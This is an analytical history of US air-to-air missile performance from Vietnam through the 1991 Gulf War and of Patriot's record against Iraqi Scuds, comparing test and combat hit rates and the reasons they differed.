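The F-4Cs did not shoot down another MiG until 23 April 1966, when a flight of four destroyed two MiG-17s with seven missiles. The crews fired one of their five Sparrows from too close. The motors of two others never lit, a fourth guided but missed, and the fifth destroyed one MiG. They fired one Sidewinder without a tone and destroyed the second MiG with the other. Across the two fights, Fino finds that four of the 15 missiles (27%) failed to launch properly and that crews fired three (20%) outside the permitted conditions.

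Those percentages come only from fights that the Americans won. On the same day in April, two other F-4Cs fired six missiles at a pair of MiG-21s and hit nothing. Including those six lowers the success rate from four kills in 15 shots (27%) to four in 21 (19%), and counting every failed attack would lower it further.

### The investigation of spring 1966

By the end of April 1966, after a year of combat, the Air Force had scored only one kill with the Sparrow. It sent specialists from its own ranks and from the manufacturers, known as the Heat Treat Team, to Southeast Asia to find out why. The team found that between 23 April and 11 May, F-4C crews had launched 13 Sparrows, tried to launch three more that never left the aircraft, and shot down one MiG.

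The success rate was therefore one in 13 launches (7.7%) or one in 16 attempts (6.3%). Both samples are small. At 95% confidence, one success in 16 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 30%, but not with one near 71%.

Even these small counts may be slightly wrong. A pilot who shot down a MiG on 30 April said that 13 Sparrows had been fired without a hit in the previous week alone, which is hard to reconcile with the team's 13 launches in almost three weeks.

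The team blamed some failures on faulty maintenance, incorrect loading and the crews. But it also reported that four Sparrows launched under ideal conditions on 23 and 24 April had all missed for reasons it could not explain. It concluded that the missile's kill probability "can be expected to be low" even with proper maintenance. A slightly improved version, the AIM-7E, arrived in mid-year and added only one kill by the end of December.

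### Motors, connectors and handling

The Phantom dropped a Sparrow missile before the missile's motor lit, so if the motor failed, the missile fell to the ground. On 14 May 1967 Captain James Craig fired a Sparrow at a turning MiG-17 before his radar had locked on, and the motor never lit. Minutes later he fired another from a mile away, apparently with a lock, and it also fell to the ground. Without a lock, the first shot would almost certainly have missed even if the motor had worked, so analysts can reasonably blame either the missile or the crew. Because causes of failure can overlap in this way, their shares need not add up to 100%, and fixing one cause may prevent few of the misses attributed to it.

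The climate of Southeast Asia damaged the F-4's wiring. Manufacturers had sealed the backs of its electrical connectors with a compound that kept out water and held the wires still, but heat and humidity turned the compound into a sticky gum. Each aircraft had 600 of these connectors, and replacing them took 2,000 hours of work and cost more than $40,000. One former F-4 pilot recalled that equipment sometimes fell off the aircraft unexpectedly, or when the crew had tried to release something else.

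The Sparrow also depended on a well-tuned radar. Brigadier General Robin Olds, who commanded the F-4 wing at Ubon in Thailand, said each of his aircraft flew 85 to 90 hours or more a month, which left mechanics too little time to adjust every system exactly. This may explain some of the "ideal" shots that missed, because a crew could have a good position and a radar lock without knowing that the radar was slightly out of adjustment.

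The Navy's missiles went through catapult launches and abrupt landings on carrier decks. Watts describes the Sparrow's electronics as hand-soldered and full of vacuum tubes, and reports that Navy investigators found crews ashore handling the missiles like ordinary bombs. On the carriers, missiles often had dents, cuts and scrapes, and sailors did not test them enough before flight. Watts quotes a malfunction rate of 66% for the Sparrow, but that figure covers 1971 to 1973, so it is weak evidence of how often missiles broke down during Rolling Thunder.

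Almost any of these faults could have spoiled a shot at a bomber too.

### Turning fights near the ground

Most air combat took place below 20,000 feet, against small aircraft that turned hard. The Sidewinder's range near the ground could be half its range at 30,000 feet, and if the target turned at 5 g, the region from which a pilot could hit it almost disappeared. Watts reports that the Sparrow's minimum and maximum ranges in a hard-turning fight could be as little as 500 feet apart. A pilot gaining on his target at 300 knots would cross those 500 feet in about one second.

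The Falcon was worse suited to such fights. Its seeker needed cooling, and the missile carried only two minutes of coolant. The pilot could not stop the flow once it started, so he had to guess when he would get a shot. If he armed the missile too early, the coolant ran out and the seeker stopped working before he could fire, but waiting meant working through a complicated series of switches in the middle of a dogfight. Olds recalled that in a 4 g turn at 10,000 feet, the missile worked only between about 10,500 and 12,000 feet from its target. Crews fired 55% of their Falcons outside the permitted conditions.

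In March 1967 the wing at Ubon described the wider problem in its tactics manual: "The F-4C now becomes the hunted as well as the hunter." The F-4C and its missiles were meant for attacks in which a controller guided the crew towards an unsuspecting target. Over North Vietnam, the enemy had ground radar and knew more about the Americans than the Americans knew about them.

North Vietnamese pilots learned to exploit the missiles' limits. Air Force debriefings from mid-1966 suggested that the pilots had noticed they were safe within about half a mile of a gunless F-4's nose. In 1967, according to Angevine, MiG-17 pilots began to circle at low altitude along the bombers' likely routes, hoping to draw the F-4s into slow turning fights. A later Red Baron study of 29 fights between F-4s and MiGs found that the F-4 crew had come close enough to use a cannon in 23 of them.

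### The visual identification rule

The Sparrow's main advantage was supposed to be its range. General William Momyer, who commanded the air campaign in its later years, wrote that crews could have detected a MiG at 30 to 35 miles and launched at three to five miles without seeing it. But the F-4C had no reliable electronic way to tell a MiG from the many American aircraft over North Vietnam, so crews generally had to fly close enough to identify the target by eye. By then the enemy pilot could probably see them as well. Momyer believed the requirement had prevented many kills.

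The Air Force's written rule was looser than this suggests. From mid-1966 to the summer of 1968, its operational order required visual identification only when the aircraft might be friendly or non-military. Navy F-4 crews had a stricter order. They could fire at a target they had not seen only if two independent sources had confirmed it as hostile or a controller had told them to shoot.

Crews had their own reasons to be cautious about firing at targets they couldn't see. The Air Force squadron Watts flew with nearly fired on other American aircraft twice in late 1967 and early 1968. In one case the radar had locked on and a controller had declared the target hostile, but the pilot in the front seat insisted on seeing it before firing, and it turned out to be a group of Navy F-4s. CSBA counts only two confirmed kills beyond visual range in the whole war.

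Some of the shots that the identification rule prevented would have hit American aircraft, so not every one should be counted as a lost kill. On a test range, the target is the only aircraft in front of the missile, so a hit rate predicted from tests does not account for the time and distance a crew needs to identify a target in combat. The rule helps explain why crews fired so rarely at long range and so often in close, turning fights, but it does not explain why some missile motors failed to light.

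### Training

Air Force pilots had little preparation for air-to-air combat over North Vietnam. Before the war, according to Angevine, a standard six-month training period included more than 100 air-to-ground missions and only six air-to-air missions. Pilots learned to fight in the four-aircraft formation the service had used in the Second World War and practised only against aircraft of their own type. Navy crews commonly went into combat without ever having fired a missile.

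Pilots were less experienced as the war continued. The Air Force sent pilots home after 100 missions unless they volunteered for a second tour, and it lowered its standards to replace them. Pilots from other kinds of aircraft learned to fly the F-4 and do all its ground-attack work in six months. Major Robert Dilger said in July 1967 that the course's 80 flying hours were not quite enough for someone with no background in fighters.

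Worse training probably led to more bad shots, but it cannot be the main reason for the Sparrow's failure. When the air war began, the average Air Force fighter pilot had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft. In the spring of 1966, before much of that experience had been lost, the Sparrow's success rate was already one in 13 launches, about the same as in the campaign as a whole. The sample is small, and hours in an aircraft are not the same as practice with its missiles, but there is no sign that the Sparrow did well early and got worse as crews became less experienced.

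### The case for blaming the crews

Some of the evidence supports the argument that the missiles were sound and crews fired them badly. Crews often fired too close, too far away or without a tone, and they sometimes did so on purpose. Before the fight of 23 April 1966, the four F-4C crews agreed to shoot as they approached the MiGs head-on to identify them. They knew they would probably miss, but wanted to put the enemy on the defensive. They fired three of their seven missiles this way. Six days later, a pilot fired a Sidewinder from a bad position to distract a MiG that was attacking another Phantom. The Heat Treat Team confirmed that crews were deliberately taking such shots because they had no gun.

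Shots like these lower the hit rate without showing that anything was wrong with the missile. They aren't necessarily mistakes either, because a missile that makes a MiG pilot break off his attack is useful even though it counts as a miss.

The argument fails for the Sparrow because too many correctly fired missiles also missed. Crews launched 13 during the team's study period, and 12 missed, including the four fired under ideal conditions. Even if the crews were at fault for all eight other misses, the Sparrow hit only once in the remaining five shots. A missile with a true hit rate of 71% would hit at most once in five shots about 3% of the time.

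The result is even clearer for the whole campaign, in which the Sparrow hit 7.9% of the time. If it hit 71% of the time when crews fired it correctly, and never otherwise, they must have fired it correctly only about one time in nine. But crews broke the limits in 3 (20%) of the 15 early shots that Fino examined. Even if they fired Sparrows incorrectly as often as they later did Falcons, 55% of the time, correctly fired Sparrows would have hit only about 18% of the time.

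The argument is stronger for the Sidewinder. Dilger thought it had a good kill probability within its limits but called it "totally hopeless" in a dogfight, because the pilot would nearly always be turning too hard to fire it. Major William Kirk, who shot down a MiG, called it "a damn fine little missile" if a pilot could launch it under the right conditions. Both thought the missile worked within its limits, but they differed about how often those conditions occurred. Crews seldom had the right conditions in combat, so it would be unfair to say they misused it.

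### The SEACAAL forecast

At least one prediction was too pessimistic. *Southeast Asia Counter-Air Alternatives* (SEACAAL), a study that the Secretary of the Air Force received in May 1966, forecast that the Air Force would lose three F-4s for each MiG-21 it shot down. It assumed that the two aircraft would fight above 30,000 feet, where the MiG-21 had the advantage. A follow-up study that December corrected this assumption, since most fights took place below 20,000 feet, where the F-4 performed slightly better.

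In the first 18 months of combat, F-4Cs shot down five MiG-21s and nine MiG-17s. At a rate of three F-4Cs lost for each MiG-21 shot down, the Air Force should have lost 15 to MiG-21s alone. It lost four to MiGs of all types, out of 69 lost to all causes. The F-4C did well against MiGs even though its missiles did badly. This was possible because a crew could miss with several missiles and still win the fight or leave it safely.

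A February 1967 briefing from the Air Force's Pacific headquarters described the May study as an attempt to justify bombing North Vietnam's airfields. If it was, the analysts had an incentive to exaggerate the threat, just as the missile programmes had an incentive to report high hit rates.

The later fighting went much worse for the Americans. Angevine reports that from August 1967 to February 1968, American fighters of all types shot down five MiG-21s and lost 18 aircraft to them, or 3.6 losses for every kill. This was worse than SEACAAL had forecast, and the reason was a change in tactics rather than altitude. Ground controllers had begun to guide the MiG-21s in low, under American radar coverage, and then up behind the formations for a single fast attack, often before the Americans had seen them.

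## What the services changed, and whether it worked, 1968 to 1991

The bombing halt in the autumn of 1968 gave the Navy and the Air Force more than three years to improve before heavy air combat resumed over North Vietnam. The Navy had already started in July 1968, when its chief, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why Navy crews were shooting down so few MiGs. According to Angevine, Moorer wanted changes that would triple the crews' success.

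### The Ault Report

Ault's findings appeared in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). Earlier reviews had each looked at one part of the problem, such as training or the combat record of two carriers, and had kept making the same recommendations. Ault's team followed the missiles from the factory to the moment of firing, and through the repair shops. It asked five questions:

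1. Does industry deliver a good missile, built to specification?
2. Do the depots that store and service missiles deliver them to the carriers in good condition?
3. Do the carriers and squadrons launch an aircraft and missile that are ready for combat?
4. Do aircrews understand the system and use it fully, and does its design suit air combat?
5. Do the repair shops return good missiles and aircraft to the fleet?

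Task teams visited factories, depots and carriers. In August more than 200 people from industry and the services met at Point Mugu, California, and drew up a list of just over 200 problems. In the three months between the review team's first and last meetings, Navy crews fired another 12 Sparrows in combat without shooting down any aircraft.

The team compared the Sparrow's success at each stage of a shot in three settings:

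| Stage | New missiles in production tests | Fleet missiles fired in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's radar and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| No misfire | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All stages | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The overall rate fell by a factor of 2.5 between the production tests and the fleet's firings at home, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat. Most of the decline therefore occurred without an enemy involved, and the Navy could have found it by firing ordinary fleet missiles in the United States before the war. The combat column comes mainly from the Red Baron studies, whose investigators could not tell a failed missile from a failed radar. It also covers the missile's performance only through the fuze, not whether the explosion destroyed the target, which may be one reason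 its 13% is higher than the 8% that Sparrows achieved in Rolling Thunder.

Ault's team blamed the high misfire rate mainly on the F-4's launcher. Engineers had designed the Sparrow to launch from a rail, then adapted it to a launcher that ejected it from the aircraft. The radar in the Navy's newest F-4 ran for only five to ten hours between failures, and its built-in test equipment traced a fault to the right component 18% of the time. A carrier at sea that sent a faulty Sparrow home for repair waited 270 to 296 days for a working one. The team also criticised the production tests for concentrating on the missile instead of the whole system and for not adequately simulating combat.

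Crews had trouble recognising the launch envelope. The F-4's computer calculated it for a bomber flying high and straight, so in a low, turning fight the pilot had to judge it by "eyeball and intuition". When experienced pilots from a Navy test squadron flew mock combat over an instrumented range, about half of their simulated shots were outside the envelope, which was no better than guessing.

Ault's team wanted the Navy to freeze the design of its existing missiles and radars and concentrate on making them reliable. It also recommended that every fighter fire a missile at least once a year and that pilots get more missiles for practice. It called for a mock-combat range on each coast and an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, California. The team warned that these changes would not turn the Sparrow or the Sidewinder into a true dogfight missile.

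The table gives a rough idea of what each remedy could achieve alone. If crews in combat had fired correctly as often as crews at home, the Sparrow's rate would have risen from 13% to 18%. If the equipment had worked as well as it did in the production tests, the rate would have risen to 39%. The stages aren't fully separate, since a crew in a hard turn is also more likely to lose its radar lock, but better training could not have fixed the Sparrow's problems by itself.

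### Red Baron and the choice of remedies

The Air Force relied more on the Red Baron studies of individual fights. Investigators found that the most important factor was which side first reached a position of advantage, and that many American losses came when a MiG-21 attacked unseen from behind. Red Baron was better than Ault's method at showing why an aircraft had been lost, but worse at finding faults in a depot or a launcher. Angevine writes that the Air Force concluded its problems were largely technical.

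The services also disagreed about how badly they had done. *The Phantom Menace* (Hankins 2013), a thesis on the F-4 in air combat, shows how much the answer depended on which aircraft they counted. During Rolling Thunder, Air Force F-4s on patrol against MiGs shot down 57 and lost 10, or 5.7 to 1. For all Air Force aircraft between October 1967 and March 1968, Angevine gives 27 kills and 24 losses. Navy F-4s shot down 16 MiGs and lost seven aircraft. The Navy compared its record with the much higher ratios of the Korean War and judged it a failure, while the Air Force, according to Hankins, was convinced it had no large performance problem.

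The Navy opened its school, known as Topgun, in late 1968, and more than 200 of its aviators had trained there by mid-1972. They practised against small, agile aircraft that resembled MiGs and learned when to fire their missiles, with more emphasis on the Sidewinder than on the less reliable Sparrow. The school started quickly partly because pilots of the F-8, an older Navy fighter with guns, had kept up dogfight training and helped Ault with his report.

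Air Force officers considered changing their training too, but they were under pressure to send pilots to the war and had no aircraft to spare. They also feared accidents. The service had cut its annual aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965, partly by limiting how hard crews could manoeuvre. Hankins reports that the service judged the commanders of its training units by how many students they graduated and how many accidents they had, not by how the students did in combat.

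Both services had flown against a real MiG-21, which an Iraqi pilot had taken to Israel in 1966. After more than 100 test flights, Navy evaluators recommended regular practice against small aircraft. The Air Force evaluators did not, and one of their stated aims was to validate the manoeuvres already in the service's manuals.

The Air Force put more of its effort into equipment. It hung gun pods under its F-4s in 1967, and crews scored four kills in the first eight uses. The F-4E, with a built-in gun, followed in late 1968. The AIM-7E-2, or "dogfight Sparrow", could hit a target as close as 1,500 feet in ideal conditions, compared with 3,300 feet for the previous version. The AIM-9E version of the Sidewinder had a seeker that could look farther to the side. The Navy also bought new equipment, including the dogfight Sparrow and its own Sidewinders with cooled seekers, so comparing the two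 services does not cleanly separate the effects of training from those of technology.

### The results of 1972

Heavy air combat resumed in May 1972 with Operation Linebacker, a new bombing campaign against North Vietnam. Sparrows hit about 11% of the time and Sidewinders about 19%, compared with 8% and 16% in Rolling Thunder. These were small gains for more than three years of work. Angevine counts 34 kills from 281 dogfight Sparrows over the whole war, or 12%. If the dogfight Sparrow had been no better than the Sparrows used in Rolling Thunder, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

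The Air Force's new Sidewinder, the AIM-9E, was a disappointment. *Combat Snap*, a report from Project CHECO, the Air Force's programme for recording the war's operations as they happened, says that Air Force crews scored 26 kills in 175 attempts (15%) with the old Sidewinder during Rolling Thunder. In 1972, only 12% of the AIM-9Es that left the aircraft destroyed a MiG. If the 19% for Linebacker covers both services, Navy crews must have done considerably better than 19%. They had both Topgun and a different Sidewinder, and the hit rates can't show which mattered more.

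Kill ratios suggest that the Navy's approach worked better, at least until August 1972. Hankins concludes that the fighting that year showed that the Navy's training was effective, while the Air Force's ratio got worse despite its new technology. General John Vogt, who commanded the Air Force's part of the campaign, said that his crews shot down more aircraft than they lost in May and June, but lost more than they shot down from late June to the end of July. From August, he said, they shot down four MiGs for every aircraft they lost.

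Vogt credited a new warning system called Teaball, which began operating in early August. Analysts in Thailand combined radar tracks with intercepted signals, including conversations between MiG pilots and their ground controllers, and radioed the MiGs' positions to American crews. Hankins argues that Teaball did more for air combat than Topgun had. The Navy's version was Red Crown, a group of radar ships off the coast whose controllers worked closely with Topgun graduates. The ships may therefore account for some of the success that people attribute to Topgun.

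The missile counts fit the argument for Teaball. In the first seven months of 1972, Air Force crews fired 149 Sparrows and scored 20 kills, or 13%. From September to December, they attempted 100 launches of the dogfight version and scored five kills, or 5%. The drop may be partly luck, but the missiles clearly did not improve while the kill ratio rose. Warnings can raise that ratio without better missiles, because a crew that knows where the MiGs are is harder to surprise and less likely to be shot down.

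Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from Teaball, because there were so few fights on either side of 1 August and other things changed at about the same time. A team of manufacturers' specialists and experienced fighter pilots had arrived in May to advise the squadrons, and by the middle of the year the Air Force had fixed the Sparrow motors that failed to light.

### Combat Snap

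The Air Force gave the code name Combat Snap to the final tests of another new Sidewinder, the AIM-9J, and to its introduction in Southeast Asia. The manufacturer, Philco-Ford, designed the missile for close fights with turning aircraft. Project CHECO records the missile's results before, during and after combat, so the AIM-9J is an unusually good case for measuring the gap between test and combat performance.

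| Firings | Target | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tests, to August 1970 | Small drones | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| Acceptance tests, New Mexico, 1972 | Small turning drones | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Acceptance tests, Florida, 1972 | Pilotless F-104 fighters | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Combat, September to December 1972 | MiGs | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Evaluation firings, February to May 1973 | Small turning drones | 33 of 39 | 85% |

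To pass the acceptance tests, 12 of 16 AIM-9J missiles had to come within 20 feet of the target's heat source, but only 11 did. Just 4 of the 9 missiles fired at F-104s, the targets that most resembled a real enemy, came that close, compared with all 7 fired at other targets. A split that uneven would arise by luck only about 3% of the time. The testers also found that the warhead and fuze were not effective enough against targets more than 16 feet away, so a missile could pass the test without being likely to destroy a MiG. The Air Force had approved the missile for combat on 8 June 1972, almost four weeks before these tests ended.

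The first combat firings, on 9 September, looked excellent. An F-4 crew launched three missiles, one of them by accident, at two MiG-19s. One missile hit, even though the pilot fired it during a 5 g turn, from well off to the side of the target. Another exploded 20 to 25 feet behind the other MiG, and the crews reported a miss. Ten days later the Air Force changed the miss to a kill, because intelligence indicated that the MiG had landed on fire and been destroyed. Without that change, the missile's record would be three kills in 31 attempts.

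A week later two F-4s chased a MiG-21 towards Hanoi at very low altitude and fired eight AIM-9Js at it, of which only the last hit. The MiG was flying straight and level, so hard turning cannot explain the misses. Investigators found that near the ground, against a target as fast as the fighter behind it, the missile had a much shorter range than the Air Force had expected. Without this chase the success rate is still 13%, with three kills in the crews' other 23 attempts.

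In the 1973 drone firings, the missile still guided successfully 85% of the time when a controller put the drone into a steep turn just after launch, which rules out the explanation that it was simply a bad missile. Part of the difference between the test and combat results comes from scoring, since the evaluators counted missiles that guided to the target and the combat record counts kills. The rest must come mostly from the conditions of the shot. Project CHECO also calculates that the AIM-9J destroyed a MiG in 33% of the fights in which crews used it. This is higher than the rate per missile because crews often fired several in one fight.

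### Instrumented ranges and Red Flag

Both services later built ranges of the kind Ault had asked for. Each aircraft carries a pod that transmits its position and movements to computers on the ground. When a pilot "fires", the computers calculate whether the shot was inside the envelope. Afterwards the crews can watch a replay of the whole fight, so they no longer have to rely on memory to settle who shot whom.

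The ranges were useful for testing weapons as well as pilots. In 1974 Congress refused to let the Navy and the Air Force develop separate dogfight missiles, and the Pentagon promised to test different concepts before choosing one. *A Review of the Management of Air Force Air-to-Air Missiles* (Moruzzi, 1976) describes the resulting trial, AIMVAL, in which Navy and Air Force fighters carried experimental seekers in mock combat on ranges in Arizona and Nevada. Unlike the drones of the 1950s, the targets were turning aircraft flown by people who were trying to win.

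But no missile leaves the aircraft in mock combat, so the exercise cannot reveal a dead motor or a faulty fuze. The computer also scores each shot by what engineers believe the missile can do. If it had used the AIM-9J's expected range at low altitude, it might have scored the missiles that missed on 16 September as hits. The Air Force continued its live firings at drones, which tested the missile properly but not in a fight, so neither kind of test covered the whole kill chain.

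The Air Force began giving its crews realistic opponents in the 1970s. Its Aggressor squadrons flew small T-38s and F-5s to imitate MiGs, and in 1975 it started Red Flag, a series of large mock battles over the Nevada desert. Experience had shown that a new pilot's first missions were the most dangerous, so the organisers wanted them to take place in an exercise. Anderegg (2001), in *Sierra Hotel*, credits the fighter pilots of that decade with building "the anvil upon which the success of Desert Storm would be forged". Anderegg was one of those pilots and taught at the Air Force's fighter weapons school, so this is a well-informed participant's judgement.

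### The independent test office

In Combat Snap, the service that wanted the missile also ran the tests and judged the results good enough. Congress tried to reduce this conflict of interest in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Until then, the Pentagon's senior testing official had worked under the official responsible for developing weapons. Supporters of the office suspected the services of testing new weapons too gently and hiding poor results.

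The President nominates the director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The services still run the tests, and the director cannot cancel a weapon.

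Pentagon leaders opposed the office at first, arguing that the services already had their own test agencies and that another layer would add cost and delay. People running weapons programmes have repeated that complaint ever since. Other critics thought the office was too weak from the start. Its first director did not start work until 1985, and it lost much of its staff in 2025. Its independence does at least make disagreements over scoring public. For example, Gilmore, a later director, refused to count a glancing missile-defence hit as a kill.

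### The air war of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, American Sparrow missiles hit 51% of the time and Sidewinders 67%. Luck cannot explain the Sparrow's rise from 11% in 1972. Even if its 1991 rate came from only 50 shots, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 65%. These rates alone do not show that the gap between tests and combat had closed, because that also depends on how the 1991 missiles had performed in tests.

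Better missiles must account for a good part of the rise. The Sparrow of the 1960s succeeded in only 23% of the fleet's firings in the United States, where crews made few mistakes and no enemy was shooting back. It did about as well on its best days in combat, 2 and 6 January 1967, when F-4 crews surprised MiG-21s at medium altitude and fired 22 Sparrows for five kills, or 23%. In later fights, mostly against low, hard-turning MiG-17s, they fired 40 for four kills, or 10%. These samples are small, but they suggest that neither training nor weak opponents could have raised the old Sparrow's success rate much above 25%.

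By 1991 the equipment was very different. Solid-state electronics had replaced the vacuum tubes. Ault's team had urged this change for the Sidewinder, mainly to make it more reliable. Newer Sidewinders could also home on an aircraft from the front, so pilots no longer had to get behind it first.

The effects of better training are much harder to separate from those of weaker opponents. Many Iraqi pilots tried to escape instead of fighting, and American radar aircraft gave crews the kind of warning that Teaball had provided in 1972. Good training gives crews more time to line up a proper shot, but so does an opponent who is surprised or fleeing. Both would raise the share of missiles fired correctly, which was 68% in Ault's combat figures, so a war against one poorly prepared air force cannot show how much each contributed.

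## Patriot before and during the 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War was also the first in which anyone used a missile defence system against ballistic missiles. In January and February 1991, about 80 Iraqi Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. The defence against them was Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system Raytheon had developed for the U.S. Army. Analysts argued for years about how many Scuds it stopped, but they disagree much less about how it worked or why it did not fire at the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers near Dhahran.

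### How Patriot works

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control van and up to eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar has a fixed face with more than 5,000 transmitting elements and can follow many aircraft and missiles at once. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an Army history of its role in the war, describes a typical attack. A Scud stayed in the air for about seven minutes. American satellites detected the heat of its motor, and a headquarters in Colorado relayed the warning to the batteries, which then had a minute or two to get ready. The radar picked up the Scud on its way down. Less than a minute before impact, the computer in the van launched two interceptors a few seconds apart, or prompted a crew member to launch them.

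Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, who served on a panel that the American Physical Society set up to examine the technical arguments, describe the interceptor in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). The missile was 5.3 metres long and weighed a tonne. Its motor burned for about 12 seconds and took it to 1.5 kilometres per second. The computer was meant to steer it along the Scud's path in the opposite direction, so that the two would meet almost head-on.

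Like the Sparrow, the interceptor picked up radar reflections from its target, but it relayed them to the control van, where the computer calculated corrections and sent them to the missile. According to the Army history, the missile's own guidance took over just before interception. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) object that Sullivan and colleagues made Patriot sound too much like a missile steered from the ground. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, so they knew the system well but also had a stake in its reputation.

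A small radar fuze in the interceptor set off 40 kilograms of explosive, which threw out about 900 metal pellets of 50 grams each. The warhead could destroy a target 5 to 10 metres away, but only if the fuze set it off at the right moment. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, put the closing speed of the two missiles at 3.0 to 3.5 kilometres per second and the speed of the fastest pellets at 2.5 kilometres per second. The fastest pellets therefore need 2 milliseconds to travel 5 metres to the side, and in that time the Scud moves 6 to 7 metres relative to the interceptor. The fuze has to set off the explosive while the Scud's warhead is still 6 to 7 metres short of its closest point to the interceptor.

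If the fuze acts 3 milliseconds late, the pellets cross the Scud's path about 10 metres behind the front of its warhead and can hit only the rear of the missile. Damage there might well bring down an aircraft, but a Scud descends without using its engine. A Patriot can therefore intercept a Scud without destroying its warhead.

Lewis and Postol used a news video of an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January to estimate that the first interceptor exploded 17 seconds after launch, at an altitude of about 11.5 kilometres. The Scud was then about 12 seconds from the ground.

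### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, twice the speed of sound, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. They expected a battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. When the Army issued Patriot to its units in Europe in 1985, the system could shoot down only aircraft.

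The Army adapted Patriot in two steps. The first, PAC-1, changed the software so that the radar could track short-range ballistic missiles and guide interceptors to them. The second, PAC-2, gave the interceptor a new fuze and heavier pellets to improve its chance of destroying a warhead.

The Army history describes two test firings against missiles. In 1986, at White Sands in New Mexico, a Patriot with special developmental software intercepted a Lance, one of the Army's own short-range missiles. The test showed that Patriot could knock such a missile off course, which the Army called a "mission kill", but would probably not destroy its warhead. In 1987 a Patriot intercepted another Patriot that engineers had set up to fly like a modern tactical missile.

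Both shots intercepted their targets, but two successes in two shots are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. Neither target was a Scud. The Army history does not record a warhead kill for either shot, and both took place before the PAC-2 missile was ready.

There is less evidence for PAC-2 itself. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service study, Hildreth (1992) reports the Army's statement that PAC-2's prewar engineering tests against missile targets were "completely successful". As Hildreth reports it, the statement doesn't include the number of shots or the type of target missile. The tests were also developmental, not operational.

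When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, only three PAC-2 missiles existed, and testers at White Sands were using all of them. Soldiers disconnected them from their instruments and flew them to Saudi Arabia with the word "experimental" still stencilled on their sides. Factories then worked around the clock, and by January the Army had 480. Crews fired 158 of them at Scuds during the war. Almost all of these were only a few months old, so, unlike the Falcons, they had had little time to deteriorate in storage. But few crews can have fired one in training.

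### Iraq's lengthened Scuds

Iraq had modified the Soviet Scud B to reach Israel and the Saudi cities. For the version it called the Al-Hussein, engineers cut the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to about 300 and lengthened the fuel tanks, which doubled the range to about 600 kilometres. GAO puts the missile's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, 2.5 times that of the fastest targets Patriot was originally designed to intercept. Lewis and Postol estimate that it was still moving faster than that, at 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres per second, when interceptors reached it at 10 to 12 kilometres.

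The changes also weakened the missile. Sullivan and colleagues give several possible reasons why it broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. It fell faster than a normal Scud, so it met stronger aerodynamic forces. The lighter warhead and longer body moved its centre of gravity backwards, which made it less stable. Its body may also have been at an angle to its direction of flight, which would have strained it sideways. After the break-up, the warhead section fell ahead of a stream of debris, and some warheads appear to have spiralled.

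Stein and colleagues deny that this was typical. They say radar printouts and recordings show that some Scuds broke up on the way down, some on the way up, and some not at all. Even on their account, the variation made the defenders' job harder, because how quickly a missile slows depends on its shape and weight. They calculate that a warhead that separated at high altitude would slow to about 1 kilometre per second by 5 kilometres above the ground. An intact Scud would fall faster, and a crew could not know beforehand which kind it would face.

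A Scud that broke into warhead, fuel tanks and motor could show up on radar as three targets. Iraq had modified the missile to extend its range, but the debris acted much like decoys. After a confusing night over Riyadh on 21–22 January, the Patriot Project Office produced new software to help the system pick out the real targets. Many batteries also stopped letting the computer launch interceptors by itself. This let crews hold fire, but Stein and colleagues note that it lengthened the reaction time, so some interceptions took place at lower altitudes.

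Hildreth lists other failures, in which the system did not launch when its operators wanted it to, launched automatically at false targets, or sent interceptors into the ground soon after launch.

### Defending cities

In the Gulf, Patriot had to protect cities as well as airfields and ports. A battery covered an area 6 to 12 miles across. If an interceptor pushes a warhead away from an isolated airfield, the warhead may explode harmlessly in the desert. Over Tel Aviv, the warhead and the debris of both missiles may fall on another neighbourhood. According to Hildreth, the Army's scorers counted a mission kill when a diverted Scud did no significant damage within the defended area. A diversion that would meet this standard around an airfield might therefore fail it in a city.

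On 22 January a single Scud got through the Patriot defences at Tel Aviv and landed in a suburb. Three people died of heart attacks, about a hundred were injured, and around 900 had to leave their damaged homes.

Stein and colleagues explain that the defenders also had to protect large urban areas, so they tried to cover more ground than Patriot's designers had intended. Some launchers stood well to one side of a Scud's path, and their interceptors had too little time to turn and meet it head-on. The two missiles could then cross at an angle of up to 30 degrees, although Stein and colleagues think this made little difference to the chance of a kill.

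The batteries in Israel also went into service in a hurry. The first American battery from Germany arrived on 19 January, a day after being ordered to go, and three days later the first two batteries were fully operational. The Israeli operators were still training at Fort Bliss, Texas, when the war began. They flew home before completing the course and, with help from American soldiers, were ready to operate within a day of landing.

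### The failure at Dhahran

On the night of 25 February, a Scud hit a warehouse near Dhahran that the Army was using as a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, was assigned to the air base. It had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire. An engagement means firing at least one interceptor, so a success rate calculated per engagement leaves this failure out.

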